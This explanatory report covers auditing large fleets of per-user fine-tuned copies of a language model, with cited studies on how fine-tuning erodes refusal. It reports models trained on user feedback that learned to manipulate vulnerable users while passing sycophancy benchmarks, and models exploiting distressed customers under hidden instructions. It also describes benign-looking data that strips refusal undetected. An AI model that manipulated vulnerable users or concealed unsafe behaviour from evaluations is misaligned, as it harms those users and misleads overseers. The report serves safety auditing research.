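# Auditing Large Fleets of Personalized AI Models

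## What a fleet of personalized copies is

A fleet of personalized AI models is a large set of copies of one language model, all in service at the same time and each changed slightly to suit one user. The developer first trains a base model to behave safely and examines it at length. It then trains a separate copy on each user's messages, documents or feedback, so that the copy writes in that user's style or handles that user's kind of work. Auditing a fleet means finding out how many of the copies, if any, have become unsafe. This is difficult because the developer has examined only the base model, not the copies that users talk to.

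### Fine-tuning, safety training and refusal

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of numbers the network uses in the multiplications and additions that turn input into output. Training adjusts the weights. A developer first trains the network to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, then fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the desired behavior.

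Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write fine-tuning as a search for a change Δθ to the weights θ:

minimize over Δθ: Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ)

Here uᵢ is the user's message in the i-th training example, aᵢ is the answer the model should give, and sᵢ is the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. A small sum means the example answers have become probable. The formula has no term for safety, so if the examples contain no dangerous requests, nothing in the training prevents the model's handling of such requests from changing.

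Safety training is also fine-tuning. Developers mostly use instruction tuning (training on written examples of good answers) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (training toward the answers that human raters prefer). The most visible result is refusal, such as when a model declines to write working malware. Refusal depends on the same weights as the model's grammar and knowledge of chemistry, so later fine-tuning for one user can change it too.

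### The low-rank adapter

If fine-tuning changed every weight, each user's copy would take as much storage as the base model. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, whose 175 billion weights fill 350 GB, so a hundred versions fine-tuned this way would need 35 TB. The paper's alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps one shared base and stores a small file of added weights, called an adapter, for each version. In the paper's setup, each adapter took 35 MB, so the base and a hundred adapters took about 354 GB.

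The method works on one weight matrix at a time. Let W₀ be a matrix of the base model with d rows and k columns, which turns an input x of k numbers into an output of d numbers. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds a second matrix, the weight difference ΔW:

h = W₀x + ΔWx, where ΔW = BA

B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is much smaller than d or k. A maps the input to r numbers, and B maps those r numbers to the d outputs. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The rank of the product BA is at most r, so with r = 8 the adapter can shift this matrix's output only within a space of eight dimensions, whatever the input. B is all zeros at the start of training, so ΔW is zero and the copy is identical to the base model. Training then changes only A and B. A constant, α/r, usually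 multiplies BA to set the scale of the change.

The adapter is much smaller than the full matrix. For a d × k matrix, an adapter of rank r holds r(d + k) numbers, while the full matrix holds d × k. A square matrix of width 4,096 therefore holds 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 8, B holds 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers and A holds the same, for a total of 65,536, or 1/256 of the full matrix. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses rank 8 and gives 4,096 as an example matrix dimension. NVIDIA's *Benchmarking LoRA Models* lists 8, 16, 32 and 64 as the common ranks. Even at rank 64, the adapter would hold only about 3% as many numbers as the full matrix.

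A model has many such matrices. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) reports 4.19 million parameters for one user's private adapter for Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion weights. That is 64 times the 65,536 counted above, as it would be if the adapter used rank 8 on two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers. At two bytes per parameter, the adapter takes 8.4 MB. A million such adapters would take 8.4 TB, while a million complete copies of the model would take about 14,000 TB.

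Running the copies is also manageable. An operator can turn one copy into another by subtracting BA from the weights and adding the product of a different pair, and *S-LoRA* (2023) describes how to serve thousands of adapters at once from one shared base. These small adapters can still change behavior substantially. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning in quality on the models they tried, with as little as a ten-thousandth of the trained parameters.

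### Weights or memory

Most personalization in use today does not change the model's weights. The service keeps a summary of the user's history, or looks up relevant pieces of it, and puts that text before the user's request. Hornstein reports in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI* that ChatGPT remembers details about its users and that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, takes notes on their preferences.

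If personalization uses only memory, a million users can share one set of weights. The remembered text may change the answers, sometimes for the worse, but an auditor can treat it as another input by adding sample memories before the test prompts and checking how the model responds. When personalization changes the weights, there is no single model to test. From here on, "fleet" means copies whose weights differ.

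Whether the extra work of training private adapters produces a better product depends on the task. Sui and colleagues compared private adapters with retrieval of user history on LaMP, a benchmark for personalization. Private adapters were more accurate on one classification task (61.9% against 55.2%) and less accurate on another (80.1% against 81.7%). Their own method, LINEUP, which uses a bank of shared components and trains only eight numbers per user, scored higher than both. Copies built that way would have far less room to differ from one another, but the scores measure the quality of the personalization, not the safety of the copies.

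### What an audit of one model establishes

An audit puts requests to a model, judges the responses and compares the result with a standard. For a small audit, Qi and colleagues wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. They ran each model at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from its answers. GPT-4 then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for harm, using the policy, the instruction and a scoring guide. The harmfulness rate is the share of answers rated 5. Developers' audits of new base models are much broader, and experts also attack the model by hand, but these audits still have a source of requests, a judge and a rule for passing.

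The quantity behind such a test is the model's failure rate, the probability that it gives an unsafe response to a request drawn from a stated distribution D:

f(θ) = Pr(the response to x is unsafe), with x drawn from D and the response drawn from p(· | x; θ)

A failure rate is defined for specific weights θ. A user's copy has weights θ + Δθ and a different failure rate, f(θ + Δθ), which the audit of the base model did not measure. The measured rate also depends on the test conditions. Qi and colleagues measured a harmfulness rate of 5.5% for unmodified GPT-3.5 Turbo with one system prompt and 4.5% with another.

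An auditor has reason to doubt that a copy close to the base model is nearly as safe, because the failure rate may change quickly with little fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, the safety-trained version of Llama-2-7B, on ten harmful examples. After five training steps, its harmfulness rate had risen from 0.3% to 50.0%.

Those examples were harmful by design, but the results with innocent data are more relevant to a personalization service. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both models for a single pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary instructions and answers, and the harmfulness rate rose each time.

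| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Fine-tuning may make a model forget some of its safety training, and data that reward helpfulness may weaken its habit of declining harmful requests. Safety declined more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories. Higher learning rates and smaller batches, which make training steps larger and less stable, generally made the decline worse.

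These results come from two 2023 models. The Llama figures come from changing all the weights rather than training an adapter, and neither dataset is one person's data. The direction of the effect is therefore more likely than its size to hold for a per-user fleet. Later work has confirmed the direction. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies in which benign data weakened safety training, and *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites work in which just 100 benign examples, which one regular user could easily supply, did severe damage.

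### Who personalizes weights today

Companies already buy frequent fine-tuning. Lin Qiao, co-founder of Fireworks AI, which hosts and fine-tunes open models, says in Observer's *Lin Qiao’s Fireworks AI Bets on Specialized Models Over General A.I. Hype* (2026) that some customers retune once a week, once a day or even every few hours. But those customers are businesses such as Uber and Shopify, and a model tuned for a business may serve many people.

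There is less evidence of personalized copies for individuals, and most of it comes from sellers. Personal AI advertises "One Person, One AI" in *Welcome to MODEL-1*. *How Personal AI Utilizes W&B to Empower Individuals With Personal Language Models*, a customer story from its software supplier Weights & Biases, describes a "Personal Language Model" that Personal AI trains on personal data and bases on the user's core memories. Workshop Labs, another startup, offers a model that learns its owner's voice and style from emails, documents and calendar entries. Neither startup's claims show how many separately trained copies are in use. In *small personalized language models as a meaningful step*, Raffel still treats user-specific models as something to build, and describes current proprietary systems as working from summaries of past interactions.

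Research systems exist on a small scale. *Small Is Enough* (2026) freezes the base weights and trains one adapter per user to turn machine-edited text back into that person's style. Most benchmark tasks that Sui and colleagues used have about 100 target users, and their storage figures for 1,024 users are projections. *Balancing Privacy, Robustness, and Efficiency in Machine Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2023) describes providers that store and periodically recheck "millions of per-user adapter matrices", but it names no provider and gives no deployment data.

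As of October 2026, no developer appears to have published a safety audit of a real per-user fleet. Current knowledge about auditing one comes from small sets of fine-tuned models, adapters that researchers deliberately poisoned, and calculations.

### A fleet of one million

Suppose a developer has deployed 1,000,000 copies of one base model, each with its own adapter, and the base model has passed its audit. Before examining any copy, the developer sets a failure-rate threshold and counts any copy above it as unsafe. If 100 copies are unsafe, the prevalence, or unsafe share of the fleet, is 0.01%, which is one copy in 10,000.

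The auditor doesn't know that there are 100 such copies, or which ones they are. Giving every copy Qi and colleagues' 330 instructions would produce 330 million responses to judge. The figure of 100 is an assumption, because nobody has published how common such copies are in a real fleet. Ordinary messages may have weakened refusal in some of the copies, and in others a user may have set out to remove it. Deliberate removal need not look suspicious. Qi and colleagues wrote ten training examples that presented the model as an absolutely obedient assistant and contained nothing toxic. OpenAI's moderation tool and the GPT-4 judge flagged none of them, but fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on them raised its harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%.

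The count of 100 unsafe copies also applies to only one day. *SafeGene* (2026) deals with customized models that keep receiving new user data, and treats the loss of safety after fine-tuning as a recurring problem. If the developer in the example retrained every copy weekly, the fleet would produce 52 million sets of weights in a year.

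## Choosing what to assure: the average, the share of unsafe copies or the worst copy

Before testing any of the million copies, an auditor has to choose the claim that the tests should support. Let pᵢ be the failure rate of copy i, and N the number of copies. The claim can set a limit on any of three quantities:

- the fleet mean, μ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)/N;
- the prevalence, π(t), or share of copies above the threshold t;
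- the maximum, M, which is the failure rate of the worst copy.

The mean failure rate across copies, μ, predicts the total number of failures. If R requests are split equally among the copies, about μR responses will be unsafe. A developer can use this figure to compare two ways of training adapters, or to decide how many people it needs to handle incidents. The mean does not show who receives the failures.

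Prevalence lets a developer make a promise to individual users, for example that no more than one in 10,000 of them has an unsafe copy. It also gives the number of copies the developer must find and retrain. But it counts a copy just above the threshold the same as one that fails every time, and it excludes copies just below it.

The maximum, M, matters when one bad copy can cause a disaster. If one copy will give its owner working instructions for a biological weapon, the good behavior of the other 999,999 doesn't remove that danger. A developer would want a limit on M before letting users personalize a model with that kind of knowledge. The maximum doesn't show how common bad copies are, and a random sample can't establish it unless the sample includes nearly the whole fleet.

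A limit on one of these quantities gives only a loose limit on the others. Every copy above the threshold adds more than t to the sum of the failure rates, so π(t) can't exceed μ/t. With a mean of 0.01% and a threshold of 1%, up to 1% of the copies, or 10,000, could still be unsafe. Conversely, the mean can't exceed t + π(t). If 0.01% of copies are above a 1% threshold, the mean could be as high as 1.01%, which is about 10 million failures in a billion requests. A developer that cares about both total failures and the number of unsafe copies has to set a limit on each.

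### Two fleets with the same mean

Suppose there are two fleets of 1,000,000 copies, and each user sends 1,000 requests. In fleet A, every copy fails once in 10,000 requests on average, and its failures are independent of each other. In fleet B, 100 copies fail on every request and the rest never fail.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet mean | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Copies with a failure rate above 1% | 0 | 100 |
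| Maximum | 0.01% | 100% |
| Expected failures in total | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Users who meet at least one failure | about 95,000 (9.5%) | 100 (0.01%) |
| Average failures per affected user | 1.05 | 1,000 |

The two fleets need different repairs. Every copy in fleet A has a weakness, so its developer should probably change the base model or the training method. The developer of fleet B has to find 100 copies and withdraw them. Both fleets have the same mean, so a developer can't tell from the mean which repair is needed.

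The difference in the number of affected users follows from Jensen's inequality. A user who sends n requests to a copy with failure rate p meets at least one failure with probability

g(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

This function rises steeply at first and then flattens, because extra failures make little difference to someone who was already likely to meet one. Jensen's inequality states that, for a function of this shape, the average of g(pᵢ) over the copies is at most g(μ). Fleet A, where every pᵢ equals μ, therefore exposes the largest possible share of users for its mean, 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 9.5%. Since g(p) is never less than p, the share of affected users is at least μ, or 0.01%, which is the share in fleet B.

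Spread changes how many people meet a failure but not the expected number of failures, which averages nμ per user in both fleets. If fewer people meet a failure, each affected person meets more of them on average. At a fixed mean, spread therefore protects most users and concentrates the harm on a few.

Which fleet is worse depends on how harm accumulates. For someone in a mental health crisis, a thousand bad responses are probably far worse than one, so fleet B, which gives 100 people repeated bad responses, is probably worse. If the first failure does all the damage, as when a copy reveals a password, fleet A is worse because 95,000 people experience at least one failure. Fleet B is also worse for misuse because it gives 100 people a model that always complies, whereas someone with a copy from fleet A would need about 10,000 attempts on average to get one unsafe answer.

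### A model of the spread

A real fleet is likely to fall somewhere between A and B. A common way to describe such cases is the beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It has two parameters, α and β, and the density at p is proportional to

p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1)

The mean is μ = α/(α + β), and the variance is μ(1 − μ)/(α + β + 1). Reducing α and β by the same factor keeps the mean fixed and increases the spread. When α is far below 1, most copies have failure rates close to zero and a few have high ones.

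*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses this distribution for a different quantity, the chance that an attack on a given harmful prompt succeeds. Two of its formulas carry over to copies. If each of n requests goes to a newly drawn copy, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − (β/(α + β))ⁿ. If all n requests go to one copy, it is approximately, for large n,

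1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] n^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole.

A user talks to the same copy every day, which is the second situation. An auditor who takes one request from each of many users' logs is in the first situation, where the formula depends only on the mean because β/(α + β) equals 1 − μ. Such an auditor would get the same results from fleet A and fleet B, apart from chance. To see the spread, the auditor would need several requests to each copy.

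The next table keeps the mean at 0.01% and gives each user 1,000 requests, using the exact form of the second formula.

| Distribution of failure rates | Users who meet a failure | Copies above 1%, per million |
|---|---|---|
| Fleet A | 9.5% | 0 |
| Beta, α = 1 | 9.1% | 0 |
| Beta, α = 0.1 | 6.7% | fewer than 1 |
| Beta, α = 0.01 | 2.4% | about 2,200 |
| Beta, α = 0.001 | 0.47% | about 1,900 |
| Fleet B | 0.01% | 100 |

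The share of affected users falls with each row of the table, but the number of copies above 1% rises and then falls. As failures become more concentrated, more copies exceed the threshold at first, but then the failures collect in fewer, worse copies. At α = 0.001, the 1,900 copies above the threshold produce about 90% of all failures. A developer who tracked only the prevalence would see a large improvement between the fourth row and the last, even though the total number of failures stayed the same and the worst copies got worse.

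The beta shape is an assumption. It would fit badly if most copies had drifted slightly while 100 users had deliberately removed refusal from theirs, because one smooth curve can't describe two separate populations.

### The same answer can be safe for one user and unsafe for another

The calculations so far assume that whether a response is unsafe does not depend on who reads it. That holds for malware but not for much of the advice people ask for. The dangerous dose of zolpidem, a sleeping pill, is ordinary information for most people but a serious risk for someone who is suicidal.

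*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defines a user-specific unsafe response as one that is safe for the general population but creates a risk for a particular group of users. Its benchmark, U-SafeBench, pairs instructions with 157 user profiles that describe medical conditions or criminal records. In 1,507 pairs, the model should refuse, as when a pregnant user orders alcohol. In another 429, the instruction comes from someone without the relevant condition or record, and the model should help. The safety score is the share of the 1,507 pairs that the model refuses. Another language model judges whether each response is a refusal, and it agreed with human annotators on 92 of 100 sampled queries.

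The 18 models tested were given the user's profile and still refused only 18.6% of the harmful instructions on average. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused 63.8%. The average refusal rate was 42.7% for requests that could assist illegal or unethical acts, 16.7% for those that posed risks to mental health and 10.3% for those that posed risks to physical health. For 15 of the models, the average rose from 21.3% to 28.0% when they were asked to write down what to avoid with this user before answering.

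These models date from 2024 or earlier, and refusal is a crude measure of safety. In one test case, a person with an arson record asks how to start a fire quickly, and not everyone will agree that the model should refuse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also helped with only 69.5% of the benign pairs, so part of its high score may come from refusing more often in general.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, grade the quality of the answer instead. Their benchmark, PENGUIN, has 14,000 scenarios across seven areas of life, including health, money and relationships. Half come from Reddit posts and half are synthetic. Each scenario pairs a question with a profile of up to ten attributes, such as age, emotional state and history of self-harm. GPT-4o, which is always given the full profile, scores each answer from 1 to 5 for sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit to the user. The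 safety score is the average of the three. On 350 cases, GPT-4o's scores correlated at 0.92 with human ratings.

Six models scored 2.79 on average when they saw only the question and 4.00 when they also saw the profile. Of the single attributes, mental health and emotional state helped most and gender helped least. When Wu and colleagues asked the models one question for 1,000 different profiles, the scores varied widely. The results also suggest that a copy that has learned about its user could be safer for that person than the base model. But these models read the profile in the prompt, and the result may not hold when a copy learns about its user through training.

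The judge needs the user's profile as well. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom?*, collected health and financial advice from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had a language model rate each answer for safety from 1 to 7. The judge rated the answers about 5 (safe) when it had no information about the user, but rated the same answers about 3 (somewhat unsafe) when it had the profile of a highly vulnerable user. For users with low vulnerability, the ratings stayed the same or rose. The exact numbers depend on the judge, which the researchers did not formally validate against human experts, but the drop appeared for all three models and in both health and finance.

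In a fleet, pᵢ therefore belongs to a copy together with its user. Two copies with identical weights can have different failure rates because their owners ask different questions and face different risks. Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, also found that the safety of one model's responses varied significantly with the identity of the user it was personalized to. An auditor who uses the same prompts for every copy and a judge with no user information will therefore miss some of the spread in failure rates, and most of it among vulnerable users. Correcting this requires access to personal information that users may not want an auditor to see.

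### Training that harms only a minority

Training can also produce the spread by rewarding it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on feedback from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for people with problems such as gambling, drinking or violence. Another language model played the user and rated each reply. The researchers trained the chatbot toward the top-rated sixteenth of conversations and away from the bottom sixteenth, then repeated the process.

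They then made 98% of the users sensible and 2% "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. The gameable users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful behavior while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. A model that failed in every conversation with the 2% and in no others would have a mean failure rate of 2%.

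The description "gullible" was not essential. In another version, with equal numbers of both kinds of user, their profiles differed only in favorite color. The model learned to behave badly with people who liked red and well with people who liked blue.

The change did not show up on public benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or toxic language, where the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original. Those benchmarks contain no cues that would identify a user as gameable. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training improved models' benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

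This is direct evidence that an average can conceal severe harm to a minority, although it comes from simulated users and small models from 2024. It also concerns a single set of weights, shared by all users, that treats them differently. Williams and colleagues expected the effect to be worse with a separate adapter for each user, but did not test this. Their expectation is plausible because a copy trained on one person's approval would not need to learn which users are gullible. A gullible person's feedback would train their own copy directly. But one person gives far less feedback than the simulated users did, so the change might be slower.

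Some developers already avoid training directly on such signals. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing production chatbots, reports that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers judged predicted thumbs-ups unsuitable as a direct training target and used them only as an additional score for ranking candidate responses.

Newer models can also exploit vulnerable users without any special training. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant and a hidden instruction to steer the customer toward an option that the model did not recommend on its own. Fourteen models followed the instruction, and twelve used the customer's distress or lack of money as an argument.

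To measure the targeting, Jiang and colleagues compared each message with a matched one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." In the nine open models, the instruction raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers short of money than for their matched controls, and by 6.7 points more for those in distress. Customers who admitted knowing little about the subject were exploited slightly less than their controls. The result shows that an auditor who tests only with calm, comfortable customers will underestimate the failure rate. It does not confirm the training effect, because the cause here is an operator's instruction.

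### Weighting by use and severity

The fleet mean counts every copy equally, even though some copies handle more requests than others. Suppose the owners of the 100 unsafe copies in fleet B send 10,000 requests each while everyone else still sends 1,000. The mean over copies remains 0.01%, but the number of failures rises from 100,000 to 1,000,000, and the mean over requests is about 0.1%. An auditor can estimate the mean over copies by sampling copies, or the mean over requests by sampling requests from the logs, and has to specify which mean the claim refers to.

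Failures also differ in severity. If copy i handles nᵢ requests and its failures have an average severity of sᵢ, the expected harm from the fleet is

H = n₁p₁s₁ + n₂p₂s₂ + … + n_Np_Ns_N

The judge that Kempermann and colleagues used similarly starts its rating from the likelihood of harm multiplied by its severity. Choosing sᵢ is difficult because a bad recommendation about a phone contract and encouragement to stop taking heart medication have no natural common scale. If sᵢ is chosen poorly, many trivial failures can outweigh one death.

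Even within one kind of failure, the number of attempts may be a poor guide to the harm done. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separately measures how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much those tactics change people's beliefs and behavior. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment with 10,101 participants in which a model's tendency to manipulate did not reliably predict how well it succeeded. A copy that rarely manipulates people may therefore do more harm than one that tries often but is bad at it.

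Weighting copies by use is reasonable when the user is the person at risk. It can mislead when the risk is misuse, because someone who wants instructions for a weapon may send only a few requests, and a copy with so little traffic would barely affect the total. An auditor can avoid this problem by setting a separate threshold for each kind of harm, for example 1% for bad financial advice and 0.001% for help with weapons, and counting a copy as unsafe if it exceeds any of them.

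## How much safety varies between copies

The number of copies whose failure rates exceed a threshold depends on how much those rates differ between copies. No audit of a real fleet has been published, so the evidence comes from small sets of models fine-tuned from one base. Two of these models can score differently for three reasons. First, they may have learned from different data, as two users' copies always do. Second, training is partly random. The adapter's starting values and the order of the examples depend on a seed, the number that starts the random number generator, so the same data can produce different weights. Third, the test is noisy. A model may refuse a request once and comply the next time, so two equally safe copies can get different scores.

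### The same data, trained five times

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, compared 150 fine-tuned checkpoints, or saved versions, of two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They trained LoRA adapters for each model on either 14,624 examples from Dolly or the same number from Alpaca, leaving out questions about safety. They repeated each training run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data, which gave 100 checkpoints. The other 50 came from an experiment in which they trained Llama on its own answers.

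The test was SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests in 44 categories. A second language model judged whether each answer fulfilled the request, and the harmfulness score is the share of requests fulfilled. The score therefore covers only unsafe requests, and the failure rate in everyday use would be much lower.

Fine-tuning on Dolly or Alpaca raised the score substantially in every case, but the amount varied by seed. In the most extreme case, two Llama checkpoints trained with the same data and settings scored 0.73 and 0.82 after four passes through Dolly. The seed explains only part of that gap. These scores appear to come from tests at temperature 0.7, where answers vary from run to run. If a model complied with each of 440 requests with a probability of 0.78, its score would have a standard deviation of about two percentage points, and the highest and lowest of five scores would typically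 be 4.6 points apart. Noise alone could produce about half of the nine-point gap. Scores still differed somewhat between seeds at temperature zero.

Fraser and colleagues also tested individual models five times each, and scores generally varied more between runs for fine-tuned models than for the base models. When asked to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama criticized the user in one run and wrote the insult in another. Fine-tuning can make a copy less safe and also make its safety harder to measure.

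The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its footnotes link to the versions released without instruction tuning, so it is unclear which versions were fine-tuned. The versions without instruction tuning would have had less safety training to lose. In a smaller experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuning on Alpaca made the model safer on average, though the results varied widely. According to its log, OpenAI evaluated each new model before enabling it, and the researchers suspected that the company had added other safeguards.

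A few unusually bad copies may matter more than the typical variation between copies. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of models trained to recognize unsafe prompts, found that full fine-tuning with 15 random seeds gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.2%. With LoRA, three seeds accounted for most of the spread, and one of them scored 77.7%. These results measure classification accuracy, not refusal, so they are only a hint that training randomness could produce such copies.

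### Which users' data moves a copy most

To separate the effect of new content from that of the training process, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. This raised harmfulness much less than fine-tuning on the original answers did. With the Dolly questions, the model became safer after one pass but ended slightly less safe than the base model.

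The mathematics of fine-tuning helps to explain this. Training moves the weights along the gradient of log p(a | u; θ), which is the direction that makes answer a to message u more probable. If the model itself samples the answers at temperature 1, the average gradient at the start of training is zero:

Σₐ p(a | u; θ) ∇ log p(a | u; θ) = ∇ Σₐ p(a | u; θ) = ∇1 = 0

The individual steps still have some effect because a real dataset is finite, but at first they have no common direction. Answers the model would rarely have written do pull the weights in a common direction.

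A user's data should therefore change a copy most when it differs most from what the base model would have written. A copy trained on its own past replies would probably stay close to the base model, while one trained to imitate its user's emails would probably change more, especially if the user writes in dialect or specialist shorthand. This is an inference from two public datasets, because the experiment included no individual users.

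However, the size of the change does not reliably predict its effect on safety. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on the same 1,000 harmless examples in nine languages. For five of the six, training in English changed the model's internal representation of harmful requests the most, but often changed its compliance with them the least. The table gives compliance with SORRY-Bench's English requests for the three smallest models, averaged over three seeds.

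| Base model | Before training | After English | After Portuguese | After Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The fall for Qwen may reflect a general decline, since the model also complied less often with harmless requests. The larger models (three to four billion weights) changed less in English but could still change sharply in another language. After training in Portuguese, Gemma-3-4B complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese requests as before. An auditor who tested only in English would miss that increase. A fleet with users in many countries may therefore contain several groups of copies, each with its own average failure rate.

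Some harmless examples weaken safety far more than others. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on sets of 100 examples and repeated Qi and colleagues' test, with GPT-4 again rating harm from 1 to 5. Random examples barely changed the average score, which was 1.18 before training, 1.13 after training on Alpaca and 1.21 after training on Dolly. Harmless but unusual examples raised it to 3.47 with Alpaca and 3.71 with Dolly, about the same as the 3.55 from openly harmful data.

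*Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies another kind of influential example, in which a harmless request that the base model tends to refuse is paired with a harmless answer. A model that learns to answer such requests may also refuse fewer harmful ones. In experiments with three models, ordinary harmless data had a modest effect and these examples had a large one, which grew with their share of the training data. Adding ordinary examples only partly offset it.

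The users most likely to supply such data may have legitimate reasons. A toxicologist, a crime novelist or a nurse who treats overdoses will ask many innocent questions that sound dangerous. But both research teams deliberately looked for influential examples, so their results don't show how often such examples occur in ordinary users' messages.

The training method also affects the result. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), two safety-trained Llama 3 models at first complied with none of the harmful requests in the test, but complied with 85.7% and 59.6% after all their weights were trained on just 100 Alpaca examples. By contrast, 100 random examples had almost no effect in the experiment by Guan and colleagues, although the models and measures also differed. *CSULoRA* (2026) also reports that the effect of harmless data was inconsistent across datasets and training settings. Copies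 in a fleet normally share one training method, so a bad choice of settings would mainly raise the fleet's average failure rate, while differences between users' data would make individual copies' rates vary around that average.

### Models that people have released

Public fine-tunes are closer to real use because many people made them for their own purposes. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), which also proposes a patch to restore refusal, started with 2,688 models derived from four small base models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A keyword search of the models' descriptions narrowed these to 1,298. A language model then checked whether each description documented the task, training method, data and safety measures, and the researchers chose a varied set from the best-documented models. The main study kept two of the base models and 14 models in total, including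 the two safety-trained reference models.

Han and Takahashi calculated a safety score out of 100 from five tests of harmful requests. The eight other Llama models ranged from 6.2 points safer than the reference to 17.5 points less safe, and averaged 4.9 points less safe. The four Qwen models ranged from 18.5 points safer to 13.5 points less safe, and averaged 0.7 points safer. The Qwen model with the biggest safety gain also scored 29.7 points lower on accepting harmless requests.

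The descriptions predicted the results poorly. A Llama model whose maker had deliberately removed refusal lost only 1.9 points, while one trained on NVIDIA's content-safety data lost 14.2. The differences might have been larger without the system prompt, which told every model to refuse unsafe requests.

Han and Takahashi also compared each model's refusal direction with the reference model's. This direction is the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. The cosines ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 for Llama and from 0.71 to 0.98 for Qwen. The cosines were only weakly related to the overall decline in safety, cybersecurity, acceptance of harmless requests and general ability.

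These figures can't be used to estimate how common unsafe models are in a fleet. The researchers favored well-documented models, selected them by hand for variety and deliberately included unsafe ones. The least safe Llama model in the set was the version Meta released before instruction tuning, rather than a fine-tune of the reference. Without that model, the average loss for Llama falls from 4.9 to 3.1 points. The models' makers also used different training methods, whereas a personalization service would probably use the same one for everyone.

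Results are also mixed in other collections. In *SafeTune* (2026), 15 of 16 fine-tuned checkpoints refused less than their reference models, but how much less depended on the model and the subject of the training data. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports that unsafe answers rose by 59.6 percentage points for UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama, and fell by 35.8 points for another, Aloe-Beta. Aloe-Beta's comparison model had no instruction tuning, which left more room for improvement. In contrast, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found UltraMedical safer than its general-purpose counterpart and Aloe less safe. The two studies may have used different versions, but their disagreement suggests that a single test is not enough to rank copies by safety.

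A faulty judge can even make a group of copies look less safe than they are. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports harmfulness rates between 5.2% and 48.7% for versions of one Qwen model trained on four different tasks. The version with the highest rate was trained to answer multiple-choice science questions. Models trained on that task often responded to harmful requests with a single letter, and the judge labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

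### A pilot to separate the three sources

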